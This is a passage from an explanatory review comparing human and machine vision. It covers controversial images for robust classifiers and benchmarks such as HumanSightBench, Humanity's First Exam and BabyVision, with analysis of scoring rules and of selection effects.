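The bounds differ only when people split five to five. The upper bound is then 50%, because a tie among all ten counts as half, and the lower bound is 0%, because the other nine outvote each person five to four. Averaged over all 1,008 pictures, the lower bound was 85.9% and the upper bound was 88.1%, which implies that people split evenly on only about 44 pictures.

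### What the robust classifiers got wrong

The table shows how often each model matched people's choices on the pictures that targeted it, beside its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Predictor | Matched people's choices | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 42.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 62.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | 49.7% |
| Majority of other people | 85.0% to 86.8% | |

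No model differed significantly from chance, which was 50%. Unclear pictures can't explain this, because even on pictures that all ten people placed in the same category, the models matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the models matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their answers, while the majority of other people matched about 93%. A further score that accounted for the confidence of both people and models showed a weak positive relationship for the two convolutional networks, but not for the transformers.

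The researchers then tested another 17 robust models from RobustBench that had not been used to make the pictures. These matched people's choices 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, with an average of 67.3%. Two people who judged the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time, 14 points above the models' average. Agreement between two people is the fairer benchmark for whether a model could pass for another participant, because one person's answer predicts someone else's less reliably than the majority's answer does. In the example with eight votes to two, two people picked at random would agree only 64% of the time.

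The 17 models agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with people. So they did not share a non-human way of sorting the pictures, which fits the finding that metamers are often specific to one network.

Among these models, agreement with people was not significantly related to robustness, ordinary accuracy or size. A comparison of only 17 models could have missed a moderate relationship, but Feather and colleagues found no clear relationship among their 25 models either.

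### Whether near-chance agreement was built in

Models look bad on these images partly because the images were chosen to make them disagree. On every image, one model answers A and the other answers B, and the person must choose A or B, so each choice matches exactly one of the two models. The scores of any pair therefore add up to 100% on the images made with that pair, and the average of all four models has to be 50%, whatever people answer.

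The individual scores are not fixed in this way. For each model in turn, Reznik and colleagues simulated 60 participants whose choices followed that model's preferences, with as much disagreement as real people had shown. The model they followed scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the pictures targeting it, so the other three must have averaged about 38%. The experiment would therefore have revealed if one of the four was a faithful model of the average person.

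The simulation covers only a model that captures people's preferences completely. If two models each matched people on 99.9% of the pictures BigGAN can generate, a search for pictures on which they disagree would find the rare ones that one of them gets wrong. If the two were wrong about equally often, each would match people on about half of those pictures. A model that scores near 50% could therefore be either nearly human-like or poor.

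The 17 other models provide better evidence of a general mismatch because the search did not target them. But the pictures were not a neutral sample, since two robust models had given opposite answers on them, and models with similar training may share some weaknesses. Agreement would probably have been higher on pictures BigGAN generated at random.

### How far the result extends

The experiment doesn't estimate how often such pictures occur. The four targeted models label 71.0% to 79.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and someone who uses them only on such photographs may rarely encounter a picture like the ones in the experiment. Even if these pictures are rare, the models' failures on them matter more to a scientist who wants a model of human vision, because a good one should also predict how people respond to strange pictures.

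All the pictures came from one generator, and the results can depend on how the images are made. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) used a different generator to find images that kept a network's response to a category nearly constant while changing the pixels, or the activity of an earlier layer, as much as possible. Twenty-five people then tried to name the category. When the search changed the pixels, people recognised the robust network's images clearly more often than the standard network's. When it changed a late layer instead, the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier, so the gap shrank.

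The test also used only eight categories. In 32 of the 56 combinations, one model's category was an animal and the other's was a vehicle, so many of the models' errors were gross. It is unknown how the models would compare with people on finer distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog.

All 21 models were robust to the same kind of change, a small one to each pixel value. Adversarial training controls a model's answers only close to the training photographs, and the controversial pictures did not have to stay close to any photograph, so the models did not fail at what they were trained to do. The comparison also included no ordinary models, so it can't show that adversarial training fails to make models more human-like. Other evidence suggests that it helps. Robust models did better than most ordinary ones in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and Gaziv and colleagues used robust models to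 compute changes that altered what people reported. A model can share some of people's sensitivities and still disagree with them about which images show lions and which show race cars.

### Images that divide people

Researchers can't optimise images directly against a person, so people might have blind spots of their own that no experiment has exposed. Feather and colleagues doubt that such blind spots are inevitable, because changing a network's training or design considerably reduced its blind spots. That result shows that a recognition system can have fewer of them, but not how many a person has.

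Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, came closer to targeting individuals. They generated digits near the boundary between two of a network's categories, or digits that two networks labelled differently. The final dataset has 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images. People gave clearly mixed answers for more than half of the images, so images that are borderline for networks are often borderline for people too.

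The researchers then adjusted networks to imitate individual participants. These networks predicted a person's answers about five percentage points more accurately than a network adjusted to the whole group. In a last experiment with 18 people, the researchers used pairs of these networks to make images that two partners should read as different digits. Partners split between the two intended digits about three percentage points more often than with the earlier images. When they did split, it was in the predicted direction about 12% more often. The effects are small, but they show that people differ in partly predictable ways even when reading digits.

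### Large changes that leave the label alone

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reversed the usual adversarial test by computing image changes that had to exceed a minimum size without altering the model's original, correct label. On CIFAR-10 images, the model stayed at 100% accuracy even when the pictures looked like coloured noise. In a pilot test, five people correctly named 85% of the unaltered images but only 8% of those with the largest changes.

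The figure of 8% comes from only 12 judgements, and people did no better on random noise of the same size, so their failure is unsurprising. The model's success is more informative, and probably arose because the search preserved or added patterns that the model uses and people can't see. Adversarial training gave no protection, as a robust model with 45% accuracy under ordinary attacks also kept its label on every image at the largest changes.

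## Visual questions that people find easy and multimodal models fail

Most of the machines in the experiments described so far chose a label from a fixed list. A multimodal model answers questions in its own words. It might be asked, for example, how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. To get this right, it has to understand the question, find the mugs, check each one for steam, count those without it and report the total. We can't tell from a wrong number which step failed.

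*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that count the same in a score but may have different causes. One picture contains a bubble with the misspelled word "cirto". Four models each read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries. They may have failed to make out the letters, or made them out and corrected the spelling. In another picture, zigzag stripes form a panda. The same models answered "cat", "tiger" or "fox", apparently because they relied on details such as the ears and stripes and missed the overall outline.

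Models can also answer some visual questions correctly from the text alone. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models can answer 42.9% of MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, without the images. A test of visual perception therefore has to exclude questions that models can answer without seeing the image.

### Two tests from November 2026

Su and colleagues, who work at or with the Chinese company ByteDance, wrote 2,876 short-answer questions about images. About 71% involve reading text, shapes or charts, and the rest include counting, following lines and judging directions. Each question had to be clear, have a single answer and be impossible to answer without the image. Three adults then answered each question separately, with up to 60 seconds and the option to zoom in. A question normally stayed only if all three were right, although a further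 review could excuse an isolated mistake. Finally, the researchers removed questions that models found easy, but they don't name those models or say how many questions they removed.

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote "seed" questions that were easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a leading model look absurd if it failed. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants that changed names, order or layout but kept the same task, and at least one model also had to get each variant wrong. Four people tried each seed with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers removed seeds that fewer than three people got right, and others that were ambiguous or had faulty answers, which left 136 families of four questions each.

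| | HumanSightBench | Humanity's First Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,876, all with an image | 544, of which 316 have an image |
| Human check | Three people per question, normally all right | Four people per seed, at least three right; variants not tested |
| Use of model failures | Removed questions that unnamed models found easy | Kept only questions that at least one model had failed |
| Published human score | None | 90.8% on the retained seeds |
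| Main measure | Right at least once in three tries | Right on all 16 tries across four variants |
| Best result | 65.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

On HumanSightBench, the eight models solved between 24.0% and 65.6% of the questions within three tries. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, solved 89.9% of the questions on recognising shapes but only 27.5% of the 131 counting questions. In an earlier round of tests, all eight models failed 61.8% of the counting questions on every try.

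At least one of the counting questions does not seem easy for people. It asks how many rings have exactly the same colour as a marked one, and the correct answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Unless the layout offers a shortcut, a person would have to count almost two rings a second to finish in the 60 seconds allowed. Su and colleagues meant to exclude questions that require extensive manual counting, but they may have missed some.

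GPT-6 Astra did much better on Humanity's First Exam, answering 98.0% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries. Even in the exam's vision category, it was right on all 16 tries in 73.9% of the families. That is higher than its 65.6% on HumanSightBench, under a far stricter scoring rule. The fact that people find a set of questions easy is therefore weak evidence of how well models will do on it.

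### One success or sixteen

The two tests reward different things. Suppose a model answers the same question *n* times and is right *c* times. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* tries, drawn at random from the *n*, is right. Pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* are right:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is 0 if *b* is larger than *a*.

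Kelly and colleagues used six tries per question and set *k* to 4. If a model is right on five of the six tries, its single-try accuracy (pass@1) is 5/6, or 83%. Any four of the tries include a right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. There are 15 ways to choose four tries, and five of those contain only right answers, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues scored a family by multiplying the pass^4 values of its four questions, which gives the probability that all 16 tries succeed. Su and colleagues ran three tries per question and reported only pass@3.

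The next table gives the results of five of the 18 models in the exam's main comparison.

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

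Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries must succeed. A few points of this gap come from refusals, which count as failures.

In nearly every family, the leading models got at least one of the 16 tries right. Kelly and colleagues conclude that these models rarely lack the ability and mostly fail to use it consistently. But one success in 16 is a very low standard, since a model that guessed right a quarter of the time would meet it in 99% of families (1 − 0.75¹⁶).

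The conclusion fits the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, least well. Its scores for "at least one of four" and "all four" are almost the same, so it answered a given question correctly either nearly every time or almost never. It repeatedly failed about 11 of the 544 questions, and asking them again would hardly help. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-try measure came from questions that a model failed on all six tries.

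### What the selection builds in

Choosing questions that people get right and models get wrong creates a gap in scores, even if people and models are equally accurate overall. Suppose a person and a model each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The person will be right and the model wrong on about 90 questions. On a test made of those 90, the person would score 100% and the model 0%. Choosing the questions that the model gets right and the person gets wrong would reverse the scores.

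Both of the November tests do this to a lesser degree, so GPT-6 Astra's 65.6% on HumanSightBench doesn't estimate how often it succeeds on everyday questions about pictures. Readers also can't tell how much the screening affected the ranking, because Su and colleagues don't report whether it used any of the eight models. This is less of a problem for the exam, since 16 of its 18 models came out after the questions were finished, but newer models may still share weaknesses with the older ones that the questions were designed to defeat.

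Selection also raised the human score on the exam. Individual people answered correctly 80.3% of the time on the original 315 seeds and 90.8% on the 136 retained ones. Each seed was kept or dropped based on four human answers, and those same answers counted towards the 90.8%, so no retained seed could score below 75%.

If every seed were equally hard and each person had an 80% chance of getting it right, about 82% of the seeds would pass the filter by having at least three right answers out of four. The recorded accuracy on those seeds would be 87.5%, but four new people would average 80% on them, because they are no easier than the rest. The real filter surely removed some seeds that were hard or badly written, so part of the rise is genuine. Still, 90.8% probably overstates how well new people would do.

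Even so, 12 of the 18 models, given a single try, scored above the human average of 90.8%. The human average covers only the seeds, while the models' scores also cover the variants, but the leading models scored about the same on both. The best models of late 2026 therefore outscored the average person on questions chosen partly because earlier models had failed them.

### Whether a person would pass all 16 tries

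Nobody gave people the 16-try test. One might estimate their score by assuming that every try is independent, with the same chance of success:

- 0.908¹⁶ ≈ 21% for a person who is right 90.8% of the time
- 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% for a model that is right 97.8% of the time, like GPT-6.2 Astra.

The model's measured score was 92.4%, so the assumption is badly wrong for it. Its errors cluster on particular questions. If it always gave the same result on a given question, only the four different questions in a family would matter, and the estimate would be 0.978⁴, or about 91%, which is close to the measured score.

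The human figure of 21% is only an illustration because nobody knows how strongly people's errors cluster, so we can't use it to conclude that the model is more reliable than a person. Someone who carelessly leaves out a letter might get it right the next time, while someone who misunderstands a question will probably fail it every time. If people were fully consistent on each question, the estimate would rise to 0.908⁴, or about 68%. If anyone who could answer one variant could answer all four, it would be 90.8%.

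It would also be hard to run the same test on people, because a person who sees the same question four times will remember the earlier answers, while each of the model's tries starts afresh. The 90.8% combines answers from different people, some of whom may be much more careful than others.

### Sight or reasoning

To find out why models failed the exam, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong answer for each combination of model and failed question, 1,492 in all, and assign a cause to each. By this count, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Many of the wrong answers were close, including 173 of the 303 counting errors.

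Other errors clearly had more to do with language or reasoning. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. In 42 cases, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different one.

The labels are approximate because the researchers only spot-checked them and a written answer may not reveal what caused the error. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and classified 72% of the errors as perception errors. This share also depends on the mix of questions and would have been lower in an exam with fewer pictures.

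Better evidence comes from varying how much a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning should help a model that has the right information but makes a mistake in using it, but may not help one that never extracted the information from the picture. The table gives Gemini 4 Carbon's scores on the 16-try measure at two settings.

| Type of question | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
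|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following procedures | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Other models showed a similar pattern. Across all 18 models, more reasoning raised scores by an average of 28.5 points on questions with strict constraints, such as a required format, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score even fell from 62.1% to 47.9%, though with only 51 vision families, some of that drop could be chance.

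Chen and colleagues propose that models lose fine detail because they describe shapes in words. In one of their examples, a model had to follow three tangled lines from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins, but switched from one line to another where they crossed. The researchers also tested image generators, which could draw the answer instead of describing it. The best one solved only 18.3% of 280 adapted questions and none of the mazes. Putting the answer into words is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem, although the image generators were different systems with weaknesses of their own.

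### Opposite difficulties

People and models struggled with different parts of the exam. On the 315 original seeds, people were least accurate on mathematics and following procedures (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). On the retained seeds, the models averaged 98% on mathematics and following procedures and 83% on vision. The two sets of questions differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the order of the categories is reversed.

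The same was true of 19 narrower skills, where the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest skills for people and the hardest for models. Some of the human errors would be surprising from a model. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. Three of four also left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

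The researchers may have exaggerated this contrast by choosing only seeds that had made a model fail at least once. In a skill where models are strong, a question writer may need a more intricate question to make one fail, and people may find that question harder too. Questions chosen without regard to any model's answers would give a fairer measure of the correlation.

### BabyVision and its comparison with children

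BabyVision, published in January 2026, is a set of 388 visual questions based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. Chen and colleagues describe no step that removed questions models could answer. The tasks include finding a missing piece, following a line through a tangle and counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all the questions and got 94.1% right, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7%. On the stacked blocks, the adults made no errors and no model scored above 20.5%.

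The researchers also tested 80 children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the average three-year-old but about 20 points worse than typical six-year-olds, and most other models did worse than the three-year-olds. This comparison is rough because the children answered only 20 of the questions, so 20 points is a difference of four questions. The children also all came from one school population and had a single 45-minute lesson for the test. A three-year-old's score under those conditions probably depends on attention and understanding the instructions as well as on sight.

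Models improved quickly on BabyVision. The next table adds scores from *Kimi K3*, a Hugging Face page that compares the Chinese model Kimi K3 with five others. The page gives BabyVision scores for Kimi K3 and four of the others, all of which could run Python code during the test.

| Observer | Correct on BabyVision |
|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1% |
| Claude Fable 5, with Python | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Python | 88.9% |
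| Kimi K3, with Python | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5, with Python | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with Python | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026 | 49.7% |

The gap between adults and the best model on BabyVision shrank from 44 points to less than four by July 2026. Some of that improvement may come from Python, which lets a model enlarge or measure part of a picture. On ZeroBench, another set of visual questions, Python raised Kimi K3's score from 23% to 41%. Hugging Face lists no BabyVision scores without Python for these models, so it is unknown how much Python contributed.

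GPT-5.6 Sol came within about five points of adults on BabyVision but solved only 37.2% of HumanSightBench within three tries, when given just the image and the question. The difference could come from access to Python, the kinds of question, or the removal of questions that models found easy from HumanSightBench. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the model Python on HumanSightBench and by testing it on the removed questions.
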